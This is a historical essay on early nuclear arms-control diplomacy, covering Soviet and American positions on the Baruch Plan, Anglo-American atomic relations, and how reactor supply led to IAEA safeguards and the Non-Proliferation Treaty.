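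On 7 November Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov*, reported that the American delegate and newspapers were attacking the Soviet plan for lacking international control. He suggested adding permanent control within the Security Council system, with its own inspectors. Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov to Cde. Molotov*, agreed two days later. He wrote that control of an atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that control of other disarmament should stop once countries had made their cuts, since after that it was "not to our advantage". He also thought it better to adopt the American wording on inspection, so that they could present the plan as a "Russian-American proposal".

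Stalin's advice in December was just as tactical. Molotov wanted to set a deadline for countries to submit information about their armed forces. In *Incoming Cable No. 2209, Druzhkov to Cde. Molotov*, Stalin (1946) advised against it because the other side would see through the move and win an easy victory.

Around the same time, Molotov said publicly that the veto had nothing to do with the daily work of control, and that a state that obstructed inspectors would be violating a decision of the Security Council. The British delegate welcomed this as an important concession, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. On 14 December an Assembly committee unanimously adopted a disarmament resolution based on an American draft but with most of Molotov's changes.

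Between October and December 1946, the Soviet Union went from saying nothing about inspectors to accepting them in principle. This is the best evidence that American diplomacy changed the Soviet position at all. But Molotov's stated reason was bad publicity, and he did not mention American bombs as a reason to give way. The American plan had made accepting inspection the test of whether a country was serious about control, so Soviet diplomats needed an answer. Proposing the first plan therefore had some effect on what they said.

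Kurchatov's work on the bomb continued without visible change. In these exchanges neither Stalin nor Molotov suggested slowing the project in return for anything, and the first reactor started up the same month. Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. He also thought Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

Gromyko was recalling events long afterwards, and his son published the statement in a book. Holloway had warned in 1994 that Gromyko's own memoirs need careful handling. But the statement agrees with everything Stalin is known to have ordered at the time.

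### Were the Soviet objections reasonable?

A government that had already decided to build a bomb could still have good reasons to dislike the American plan.

The Soviet Union's best reason for refusing inspection was that inspectors would find targets for an American attack. According to Gordin, the United States had no agents on the ground in the Soviet Union, so its planners knew little about where important plants were. Inspectors with free access to the whole country would have told them. Some American officers were already discussing an attack on the atomic plants of unfriendly countries, and the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with.

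Inspection also threatened the way Stalin governed. The secret police supervised the atomic project and used prisoners for much of the construction. Each plant had a police representative who watched the director. One of these officers told Khariton at a banquet that a surprising number of letters had arrived denouncing Khariton, but that he believed none of them. The Americans wanted inspectors to be able to question staff at such plants. Stalin could hardly have ignored the danger this posed to his police state, though other countries had no obligation to protect it from scrutiny.

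The Soviet Union was right about the votes when it complained of American domination. It could expect countries friendly to the United States to outvote it in the new Authority, as they did in the commission. But the veto it wanted would have let it block fair punishment as well as unfair punishment.

Moscow was also right that the American plan set no date for giving up the existing bombs.

Other Soviet arguments were poor. In July 1946, according to the Ashburton Guardian, Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. But governments wanted inspection because they did not expect each other to cooperate.

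Soviet delegates also opposed the plan because any serious inspection would have exposed Kurchatov's project, a reason they could not give. Stalin would probably have refused on that ground alone, so it is difficult to tell how much the other objections mattered. Washington could have tested his sincerity by offering a plan with narrower inspections and a fixed date for disposing of American bombs, but it never did.

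### Three explanations of the refusal

Holloway thinks Stalin's two priorities after Hiroshima were to build a bomb as quickly as possible and to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage from having one first. The second required looking tough, which explains Molotov's behaviour in London. Stalin told his colleagues that if the Americans and British thought they could intimidate the Soviet Union, they would keep doing it.

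Holloway thinks Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, rather than an American attack in the 1940s. Stalin invested in rockets, radar and jet engines as well as the bomb. If Holloway is right, an American promise not to attack would not have removed Stalin's reason for wanting a bomb.

Bohr had urged Western leaders to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, hoping that the common danger would lead to cooperation. Holloway began his book sympathetic to this idea but concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. Even so, he told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that a frank statement at Potsdam might have left less bitterness. He also pointed out that between Hiroshima and June 1946 the two governments never discussed the substance of the problem, only the arrangements for a commission.

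The Russian historian Vladislav Zubok puts more weight on the monopoly itself. He and Yuri Smirnov, a physicist who had worked in the Soviet programme, wrote in the Cold War International History Project bulletin that Stalin had told his scientists to end it. Either a ban that destroyed the American bombs or a Soviet bomb would have done this. On this reading, Stalin did not need to choose between Gromyko's proposal and Kurchatov's reactor. In *A Failed Empire* (2007), Zubok describes Stalin as wanting both security and an expanding empire, so reassurance alone would not have satisfied him.

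Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko are harsher about Soviet diplomacy in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). In Bischof's summary of their argument (*The Nuclear Age*, 2010), Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as destroying the balance of power. He offered a "semblance of cooperation" at the United Nations, where he could veto anything, while treating the bomb as his most urgent problem. The Times Higher Education review of the book remarks that Moscow had no equivalent of Stimson, an insider who took the need for agreement seriously. Craig and Radchenko do not think Washington was serious about agreement in 1946 either.

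Radchenko also argues in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* that the bomb's implicit threat made cooperation between the superpowers increasingly remote and the Cold War practically inevitable. "Inevitable" seems too strong, since the two governments were already quarrelling over Poland before the Trinity test. But he and Holloway agree that American pressure made Stalin less willing to compromise.

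None of these historians believes that Stalin would have given up his bomb for the plan on offer. They differ over how far the American bomb caused his hostility, and they cannot yet settle that from the archives. Holloway wrote in 1994 that the most important collections from Stalin's time were closed, and that he had found nothing on the role of nuclear weapons in the Berlin blockade. Russia has since published many documents about the bomb project. But the cables released in 2020 are negotiating instructions, and Stalin seldom explained his deeper reasons in writing. Historians have not yet produced a record of him discussing whether any kind of control would be worth giving up the bomb for.

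### How much the lead sped up the Soviet bomb

The American lead helped the Soviet bomb project. Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to make the project his first priority, and his scientists learned from American research what to build.

The change in priority probably mattered more. A project that had asked for 400 more people in May 1945 became a national industry within a few years. Stalin had known about the American work during the war, but he changed his mind because he saw the bomb destroy a city and realised how the United States might use it in diplomacy. Peace also freed people and factories, and some expansion would have followed the German surrender anyway.

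In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. Fuchs and the other spies therefore saved two or three years at most, and Moscow lost some of that time to the uranium shortage.

The Soviet project did not depend on the American monopoly. Stalin had ordered the first research in 1942, nearly three years before Trinity, and Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb on their own. If the United States had never built one, they might have remained a laboratory group for years. After Hiroshima, probably no offer that Truman could have got through the Senate would have stopped them.

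## How the monopoly shaped what Washington would offer

Truman could offer Moscow only what the Senate, the armed services and the public would let him give up, and all of them valued the monopoly. Between 1944 and 1946 American leaders had several proposals before them that were more open than the Baruch Plan. Their treatment of these proposals is the best evidence on whether having a lead makes a country less willing to give it up, though quarrels with Moscow would have made the American offer tougher anyway.

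### Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned about the bomb project in England. He concluded that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace and that an arms race would follow. In lectures that The New York Review of Books published in 1964, Oppenheimer said Bohr's remedy was for Roosevelt, or someone speaking for him, to talk to Stalin privately about the future of atomic energy while their countries were still allies.

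In a July 1944 memorandum for Roosevelt, Bohr argued that a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage, however great (quoted in Bohr, 1950, *Bohr Letter to UN*).

Churchill received Bohr badly that spring and spent part of the meeting bickering with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Roosevelt was friendly in August, and Bohr left encouraged. A month later the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and rejected telling the world about the project with a view to an international agreement (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). They also ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

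Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a private talk with Stalin before any public announcement. Bush (1944) also misunderstood Bohr, recording in *Bush's Memo of Conference* his impression that Bohr favoured using the bomb as a threat against Germany and having Britain and America keep the peace with it afterwards.

Bohr tried again in March 1945. He warned that if the Americans waited until their preparations were well advanced, an approach to Moscow might have "the appearance of an attempt to coercion". Roosevelt died a few weeks later, and Oppenheimer did not know whether the president had read the warning.

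Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down ten months before the Trinity test, so the monopoly itself cannot explain their refusal, though the prospect of one may. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) argued for keeping the monopoly, writing that the United States would be much safer, and world peace more likely, if the country continued to lead in atomic weapons.

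### Bush and Conant's memorandum

On 22 September 1944 Roosevelt called Vannevar Bush to the White House and told him he wanted complete exchange of atomic information with Britain after the war. Bush thought too close a partnership with Britain might damage relations with Russia, but he could not say so because Cherwell was in the room. Three days later Bush complained that the president "had thought the matter only part way through", according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

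On 30 September, Bush and Conant sent Stimson their own ideas, which Zaidi and Dafoe summarise. They wanted to share scientific information with every country and keep only manufacturing and military details secret. An international organisation would carry out inspections. They warned that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union, and that the United States would not be able to monopolise the raw materials in future.

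Stimson did not take up the plan. In December he advised Roosevelt to give Moscow no atomic information without a "real quid pro quo", such as a more liberal Soviet government. He was already treating the expected lead as something to trade for concessions, including one that Stalin would never make.

The Interim Committee came closer to Bohr's idea. On 21 June 1945 it agreed that Truman should raise the subject with Stalin at Potsdam. Truman instead made his brief remark about a powerful new weapon, leaving his interpreter behind to keep the conversation casual. Oppenheimer called this "carrying casualness rather far".

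### Stimson's memorandum and the cabinet

By September 1945 Stimson had stopped asking for changes inside the Soviet Union. He now proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. The United States would also impound its existing bombs, provided none of the three countries would use one in war unless all three consented. The three might then share the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

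He wanted Washington to put this directly to Moscow, because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a group that included many small nations. He expected Soviet distrust to grow and the Soviet bomb project to speed up if the Americans simply went on negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He admitted that his approach might let Moscow build a bomb a little sooner.

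In the same memorandum, Stimson still called the American achievement "a most potent lever" for getting the proposals accepted. He wanted to use the American lead to get one modest agreement quickly, before that lead shrank.

The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe blame this confusion partly on Stimson's lack of clarity. Patterson later pointed out to Truman that Stimson had not recommended revealing how to make the weapons.

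Truman asked for written opinions, and several survive in the President's Secretary's Files. Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, agreed with Stimson and thought there were no substantial scientific secrets to keep. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, regretted that the government had not approached friendly nations immediately after using the bomb. He proposed that scientists from the three main powers meet to explore controls and mutual inspection. Tom Clark, the Attorney General, opposed sharing information with Russia and wanted Truman to take the question to Congress.

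In his message to Congress of 3 October, published by the Truman Library, Truman asked "as a first measure" for a law to control atomic energy at home. He said he would discuss international arrangements with Britain and Canada first and with other nations later. Stimson had also wanted to consult Britain first, but he had wanted to approach Moscow soon afterwards. Truman's plan delayed that approach, and Stimson had left the government and could no longer argue for it from within.

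### Bush's stages and Byrnes's trip to Moscow

Bush gave Byrnes a more detailed plan on 5 November, shortly before the talks with Attlee and King. It was the first American proposal to set out stages. A United Nations agency would first spread scientific information and give scientists access to basic research in every country. International inspections would follow, along with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

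It left open what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves suggested that the country go on producing bomb material but announce that it was storing the material in bars and not assembling it into weapons. Once international inspectors existed, they could check this. Bush and Groves thought the only disadvantage would be some delay before the country could use the material in a war.

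Groves's support for this idea is surprising, since he opposed almost every other concession. Washington never made the announcement. By April 1947 it had no assembled bomb, so it could have offered Moscow a visible sign of restraint while giving up very little.

The joint declaration of 15 November adopted Bush's stages. But Bush complained to Stimson about the way the government was working, saying he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular".

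Byrnes took a version of the Bush plan to Moscow in December. He had come to favor cooperation after seeing that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. His officials had loosened the plan so that a stage could begin before earlier ones were complete. This would have allowed faster progress, but Washington might have had to share information before inspection was working.

Before the talks began, Vandenberg and other senators complained that Byrnes had told them little about his plans. The text Byrnes presented in Moscow left out important passages about stages, which upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. He came home with Soviet agreement to a commission but no agreement on what it should propose. Oppenheimer recalled that Byrnes had been "touchingly afraid" of being asked how to make a bomb, and that the Soviets were less eager to discuss the subject than he was.

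The senators also asked what "safeguards" meant. According to Oppenheimer, their question led Byrnes to appoint Acheson's committee, which produced the most ambitious American plan. So pressure from Congress did not always narrow the proposals, but it did make the government define what it would demand before it gave anything away.

### The "secret", the spies and the Atomic Energy Act

Many Americans believed that the bomb depended on a single secret that a careless government could give away. *Excerpts of Letter from Senator Kenneth McKellar to President Harry Truman* (McKellar, September 1945) called it dangerous to give "this formula" to Russia or anyone else, including Britain and Canada, which had helped develop the bomb. In polls that month, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret, although 90% expected other countries to build a bomb soon.

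Scientists repeatedly explained that the basic physics was public and that the hard part was industrial. Officials knew this too. In early 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the "secret" was mostly engineering experience and "top notch" American management. But they concluded that the government should guard information about industrial uses of atomic energy as closely as information about bombs, because a country that had the industrial information would be close to having the bomb information.

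In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy network in Canada had collected atomic information. Groves may have leaked the story to the press, though historians also suspect the FBI. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Truman, Attlee and King already knew about the network when they met in November 1945. They called for a United Nations commission anyway, so knowing about the spying did not by itself stop them from making an offer, but the publicity made further offers harder.

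Congress was then considering Senator McMahon's bill to create a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The original text raised the possibility of exchanging some scientific information with other countries. After the spy story broke, the section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, about seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The Act prohibited exchanging information about industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and it allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data.

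In February, Truman had asked McMahon for a more flexible law, one that would let the new commission carry out any international agreement at once (Truman, 1946). The Act allowed a later treaty to override its terms, so it did not rule out the Baruch Plan. But it put into law the order that Moscow objected to, with safeguards first and American information afterwards, and it let Congress decide when the safeguards were good enough.

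### Relying on the bomb

The American armed forces shrank from about twelve million people in mid-1945 to about three million a year later. Voters wanted soldiers home, and officials increasingly counted on the bomb to make up for the shortage of troops in Europe. Each month of demobilisation therefore made the monopoly harder to give up, even though there were too few bombs to do what planners expected.

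The Joint Chiefs recognised in early 1946 that the American lead would fade, and advised taking "all possible action" on control before other nations had bombs. But in the same paper they advised that "Progress should not be hurried". They wanted satisfactory controls in place before the United States disclosed any specialised technology, and they opposed exchanging information about raw materials for the time being. They also doubted that any realistic system of inspection would work. A negotiator probably could not have followed all of this advice before the United States lost its lead.

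Baruch asked senior officers for their views in May. Leahy, in *The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief of the Army*, advised against any treaty limiting bomb production until inspection had been shown to work and the allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies. He thought the bomb should be useful in negotiating those treaties. The treaty with Japan took effect only in 1952, three years after the American monopoly ended, so on Leahy's terms the United States could not have limited its production before then.

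Truman wrote his letter about not throwing away "our gun" in July. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* connects his attitude with the 1930s. Truman believed that the Second World War would not have happened if Stimson, then Secretary of State, had been able to threaten force when Japan seized Manchuria. Having drawn that lesson, he was unlikely to give up the strongest weapon in the world for a promise. Nor could any inspection system fully meet his condition that others must first be unable to arm against the United States.

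Wallace described how this looked from abroad in his own letter that month, which History Matters reproduces. Besides the bombs and bases, he listed $13 billion for the War and Navy Departments and a plan to arm Latin America with American weapons. He thought other countries would conclude that the United States was only "paying lip service to peace".

### Why Truman chose Baruch

Truman needed someone the Senate trusted, and conservatives liked Baruch. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman gave Baruch the power to make policy as well as present it, passing over both the State Department and the government's atomic experts. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson's committee. He brought in friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy, and the State Department tried and failed to choose his advisers.

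Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch, and later said that Baruch had wanted public recognition. But a treaty needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and senators might have rejected an agreement negotiated by someone they disliked. Appointing Baruch made it more credible that the United States would ratify what it signed. It also made the Soviet Union less likely to sign, because Baruch added the demands about punishment and the veto.

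Baruch also had little interest in compromise. He and his associates believed that their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they expected the United States to remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades if Moscow refused. This is the clearest case of the atomic lead making an American negotiator less willing to bargain, because he thought he could easily accept failure.

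### Did the lead itself make Washington less willing?

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have put mines and factories under an international body. That went well beyond Bush's exchange of information, so the American proposals did not simply shrink. The more consistent change was in when the United States would stop making bombs.

| Proposal | What Moscow would have to do | When the United States would stop making bombs |
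|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | Stop its own bomb work | When Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same |
| Bush, November 1945, with the supplement by Bush and Groves | Open up basic research, then accept inspectors | It might stop assembling them during the talks |
| Acheson's committee, March 1946 | Hand over mines and dangerous plants | At a stage that the American government would choose |
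| Baruch, June 1946 | Accept international control, and penalties without a veto | After the control system was working |

Estimates of how long the monopoly would last made it easier to wait. Stimson and Patterson cited a range of four to twenty years and concluded that the government should act at once, because even a twenty-year monopoly would end. The Joint Chiefs expected a great power to need five to seven years to build a bomb with foreign help and fifteen to twenty without it. Groves usually said twenty years, and in early 1946 he persuaded Truman that the monopoly would last a long time. A president who believed him could expect to get better terms by holding out, or at least to lose little. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a leader who expected the monopoly to last more than five years preferred no deal even when the other side was honest.

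Soviet behaviour is the obvious rival explanation for why Washington's position hardened, and some of the hardening would have happened without the bomb. Quarrels over Poland, Romania, Iran and Turkey reduced American trust in the same months, and by mid-1946 Truman had decided that concessions would not work on Moscow.

Distrust of Soviet aims cannot fully explain Washington's unwillingness to share atomic knowledge, because Washington was unwilling to share it with Britain too. Britain was an ally that had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill at Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after the war. The Atomic Energy Act ended that collaboration. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, and Ernest Bevin told colleagues that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly".

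The comparison is imperfect because Congress did not know about the wartime promises when it passed the Act. Fear of leaks to the Soviet Union was also part of the reason for excluding Britain, since one of the spies exposed in 1946, Alan Nunn May, was a British physicist. Still, the British case supports the view that Americans had come to treat atomic knowledge as a national possession to be kept from every other country.

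### Was there a missed chance?

Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer and better-informed American policy would probably not have produced an agreement. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors, where the two countries had equal forces and fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or where American and Soviet leaders were far more afraid of an arms race.

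Others think Washington could have achieved more. *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, James Chace's 1996 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" if Truman had followed Stimson and Acheson's advice. In *A World Destroyed* (1975), the historian Martin Sherwin placed the decisive choice earlier, arguing that Roosevelt had a real alternative in Bohr's proposal but chose to keep the bomb as an Anglo-American advantage over Moscow.

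In *The Quest for Security* (1974), Barton Bernstein concluded that neither the American nor the Soviet government was prepared to take the risks that the other required. That conclusion puts him closer to Zaidi and Dafoe than to Chace, although he often appears on Chace's side of the debate because he criticised the American terms as one-sided.

The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis doubts that a kinder American policy would have helped. In *We Now Know* (1997) he argued that a cold war was unavoidable while Stalin ran the Soviet Union. He has also criticised Truman for committing the United States to international control in late 1945 before getting anything in return. Craig and Radchenko see no missed chance because they think neither side wanted an agreement enough. They also believe that Truman was at first more inclined to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end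 of his life, which weakens the argument that things would have gone better if Roosevelt had lived.

Comparing what each proposal would have required of Stalin helps to test the view that a chance was missed. Bohr's approach was early and friendly, but it aimed at an open world. He wrote in his March 1945 memorandum that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to be open to international control. Stalin would probably have found this harder to accept than the Baruch Plan, which covered only atomic work. Bohr knew how unusual such openness would be for the Soviet government, and hoped a great common danger would change its character.

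Stimson's proposal had the opposite weakness. It included no inspectors, so Stalin could have signed it without exposing anything. He had ordered an all-out bomb project three weeks before Stimson wrote, and he could have continued it in secret while the United States stopped production. Such an agreement was possible, but it probably would not have controlled anything for long.

A private talk with Stalin in 1944 still seems to have been worth trying. He already knew about the project from his spies, so telling him would have risked little, and he had not yet made the bomb his first priority. The chance of success was small, but Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea without assessing that chance. It also seems worthwhile for Washington to have proposed a fixed date for disposing of American bombs in the 1946 talks, if only to hear Moscow's answer. At the least, the Americans missed some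 low-risk opportunities to find out what Stalin would accept.

### What one failure can establish

A single failure refutes the claim that a large lead always brings influence over the rules, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a lead does.

Suppose one person believes that a leader in a dangerous technology gets an agreement 80% of the time, another believes it happens 20% of the time, and an observer thinks both views are equally likely to be right. If talks then fail, the observer should consider the second view four times as likely as the first, because failure had an 80% chance under the second view and only a 20% chance under the first.

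But if the two countries were so hostile that their talks had a 90% chance of failing regardless of the lead, the first view would put the probability of failure at 92% (90% plus a fifth of the remaining 10%) and the second would put it at 98%. Seeing the talks fail should then move the observer only from 50% to about 52% in favour of the second view. The real talks resembled these if Zaidi and Dafoe are right that the failure was overdetermined.

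Particular decisions are more informative. Byrnes expected the bomb to help him, saw that it did not, and changed his approach within three months. Baruch preferred no agreement to a weaker one because he expected the lead to last. These episodes show how a lead can affect the people who hold it, but they are not independent tests, because the same few officials were dealing with the same rival throughout. Separating the effect of a lead from the effect of this rivalry requires comparing these years with later negotiations, when the United States was still ahead in nuclear technology but no longer had a monopoly.

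## Where American nuclear leadership did shape rules

The United States never got Stalin to accept its inspectors, but over the next three decades it got dozens of other countries to accept inspections and limits on their nuclear work. These agreements are the best evidence that a technological lead gives a country influence over the rules. Most were signed after the American monopoly ended, and most of the countries that signed them were buying from the United States or relied on it for defence.

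Britain is a harder case. It needed American money and protection after 1945, but it had helped start the bomb project and had scientists who could build a bomb at home.

### Britain's terms and how they changed

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States. Its scientists had worked out how to make a uranium bomb. When Roosevelt proposed a joint project, Brown recounts, the British thought they were ahead in the science and showed no enthusiasm. A year later the Americans had a far larger project, and Britain could not spare the steel or skilled men for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge warned Churchill that Britain's research was "a dwindling asset".

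In August 1943, the United States and Britain agreed to work together on the bomb, and Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) sets out the terms. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent, and neither would give information to third parties unless both agreed. In return, Churchill let the American president decide what share Britain would get of any commercial benefits after the war. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) notes that Britain formally approved the atomic bombing of Japan, so the consent clause had some force.

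In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and King signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this included help with building plants. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by the State Department adviser Arneson, says Truman replied that he had meant only basic science. American negotiators also worried that they would have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which might disrupt the talks there on international control. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily over raw materials, where they gained most, but not over information. The Atomic Energy Act then prevented most sharing. Roitto (2015), in *Dissenting Visions*, concludes that Washington seems to have practised "atomic diplomacy" against the British.

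Britain built its bomb despite the cut-off, which was only one of its reasons for doing so. When Churchill told Parliament in November 1945 that Britain had presumably already agreed to make atomic bombs, nobody challenged him, according to History of Government's *What's the context* (2022). A committee of ministers approved a plutonium reactor that December. In October 1946 two economic ministers objected to spending £30–40 million on an enrichment plant, but Bevin overruled them, saying that Britain had to have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The British Academy dates the remark to October 1946, while Brown places it at the secret meeting in January 1947 that authorised work on the weapon itself.

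Washington reopened talks with Britain in late 1947 because it was short of uranium. The two countries had been splitting new ore equally, and Britain was storing ore that American plants needed. In January 1948 they reached a new arrangement, which Lovett described to a committee of Congress (Lovett 1948, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*). The British negotiators had orders not to give up any of their stockpile of about 3,200 tons. The Americans told them that nobody in the West could feel secure if a lack of ore held back American bomb production. After going home for new instructions, the British agreed to give up most of the stockpile. They also let the United States have all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years, and gave up their right to consent before the United States used the bomb. Lovett thought the exchange of information was "heavily loaded in our favor".

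This is the clearest case of American leverage during the monopoly years. Britain gave up things it had meant to keep, and the American argument worked because Britain relied on American bombs for its defence. The bomb was not the only source of pressure, because Britain also needed American money and Congress had not yet approved the Marshall Plan for aid to Europe.

The United States did not get Britain to abandon its own weapon. It had not insisted on this in January 1948, and according to a U.S. Department of State record from that summer, American officials had not assumed the British would refrain from making bombs. In 1949 General Eisenhower offered to supply Britain with bombs if it dropped its programme, and the British refused, according to The Independent. That December, *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, described a draft agreement under which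 the United States alone would make the bombs and all three wartime partners would share research. Fuchs's exposure as a spy a few weeks later ended the talks, so nobody knows whether Britain would have kept to it.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and later tested a hydrogen bomb. In 1958 the United States agreed to share information about weapons with Britain. The British had wanted this cooperation in 1945 but got it only after showing that they could build these weapons without American help. The shock of the first Soviet satellite in 1957 also helped to change American minds.

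Britain never recovered the right of consent to the bomb's use. In December 1950 Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, but refused to put this in writing. Jessup (1950) recorded the exchange in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*. American officials then had the promise removed from the agreed record, and the public statement said only that Truman wished to keep Attlee informed.

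### The bomb and the alliance of 1949

Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, four months before the first Soviet atomic test. It committed the United States to help defend Western Europe. That promise was easier to make because Washington already relied on the bomb to make up for its shortage of troops there. Some Europeans thought the bomb had already protected them. Hansard (1951) records a British member of Parliament citing a colleague's view that the American monopoly had deterred the Soviet Union since 1945.

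It is hard to say how much the monopoly added. Bevin and other European ministers had asked for an American commitment mainly because they feared Soviet power and a revived Germany. The United States also had by far the world's largest economy. The alliance kept growing after the monopoly ended, with Greece and Turkey joining in 1952 and West Germany in 1955, so its members evidently valued American protection even when Moscow also had bombs.

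That protection did produce at least one rule about nuclear weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised in 1954 that West Germany would not make atomic weapons on its soil, as part of the agreements that brought the country into the alliance. West Germany wanted allies, an army and an end to the occupation, and had little chance of getting them without such a promise.

### How supplying reactors became a way to set rules

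By the early 1950s some American officials thought secrecy was reducing their country's influence. One government paper in the ICAAD archive, written after the third Soviet test in 1951, warned that countries the United States had refused to help with reactors were turning to Britain, France and the Netherlands. It argued that withholding the technology "force[d] its development abroad" when other nations could have relied on the United States. It also warned that Moscow might offer help first.

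President Eisenhower changed the policy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the government to export reactors and fuel under agreements with individual countries.

American supply turned into international rules in five steps:

1. **A bilateral agreement.** A country that wanted a research reactor signed an agreement with Washington. Turkey was the first, in 1955. The standard version offered up to six kilograms of uranium-235, diluted so that the fuel was at most 20% enriched and unsuitable for a practical bomb.
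2. **Conditions on use.** The buyer promised to use the reactor and fuel only for peaceful purposes and not to pass them on without permission.
3. **Inspections.** American officials could check the buyer's records and visit the reactor. If the buyer broke its promises, Washington could stop sending fuel and ask for the return of what it had supplied.
4. **Transfer to an international body.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. From 1963, starting with Japan, the United States handed its inspections over to the agency through agreements that all three parties signed.
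5. **A general treaty.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material, including any they had produced themselves.

A reactor needs new fuel regularly, so the supplier can withhold fuel long after selling the reactor. This arrangement avoids much of the Baruch Plan's commitment problem because neither side has to give up everything first. The buyer allows inspections, the supplier sends another batch of fuel, and either can stop if the other cheats. The buyer also had to accept much less than the Baruch Plan would have required of Moscow, since inspectors at first visited only what the supplier had sold.

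In a 1957 report quoted by Miller (2017) in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the National Security Council predicted that American pre-eminence in peaceful atomic energy would "enhance general acceptance of effective safeguards". The United States also kept enriched uranium cheap, which encouraged countries to buy reactors that ran on it instead of natural-uranium reactors, which were better suited to making plutonium for bombs.

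A serious weakness of the policy was that it spread skills and equipment that could help a weapons programme. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully but had not accepted inspections, and it described the explosion as peaceful.

### What the Soviet Union gained

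The Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA but initially opposed strong inspections. It changed its position in 1963, and in August 1967 it and the United States submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then it had a large arsenal, and the treaty did not require it to give up any bombs or admit any inspectors. It only had to promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

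Moscow had its own reasons to want such a treaty. *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025) reports that both superpowers at first kept nuclear weapons to themselves, but that this policy began to break down in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union promised to help China get the bomb, then withdrew its help in 1959 as the two governments fell out. China tested a bomb anyway in 1964. Meanwhile, the United States was discussing a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed crews from allied countries, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to the weapons. Washington dropped the plan before the two sides agreed on the treaty's text.

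In a 2019 book roundtable (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, *ISSF Roundtable XI-9*), the political scientist Andrew Coe describes the treaty as collusion between the superpowers. He argues that if Washington had let its allies have the bomb, Moscow would have done the same for its own. Neither would have gained much over the other, and both would have lost influence over their allies, so they did better by keeping the bomb from everyone else. Miller notes that the Soviet Union also used fuel supplies and inspections to control its clients' nuclear programmes.

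CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, finds that cooperation is more likely when neither side worries that the other will gain more, when leaders think far ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. The first condition was missing in 1946, but a later treaty that let both sides keep their weapons came much closer to meeting it.

The Soviet Union accepted the treaty's rules after it had largely caught up with the United States, and the rules restricted other countries far more than it. Soviet support for the treaty therefore does not show that the American lead gave Washington influence over Moscow.

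### Did American pressure stop other countries?

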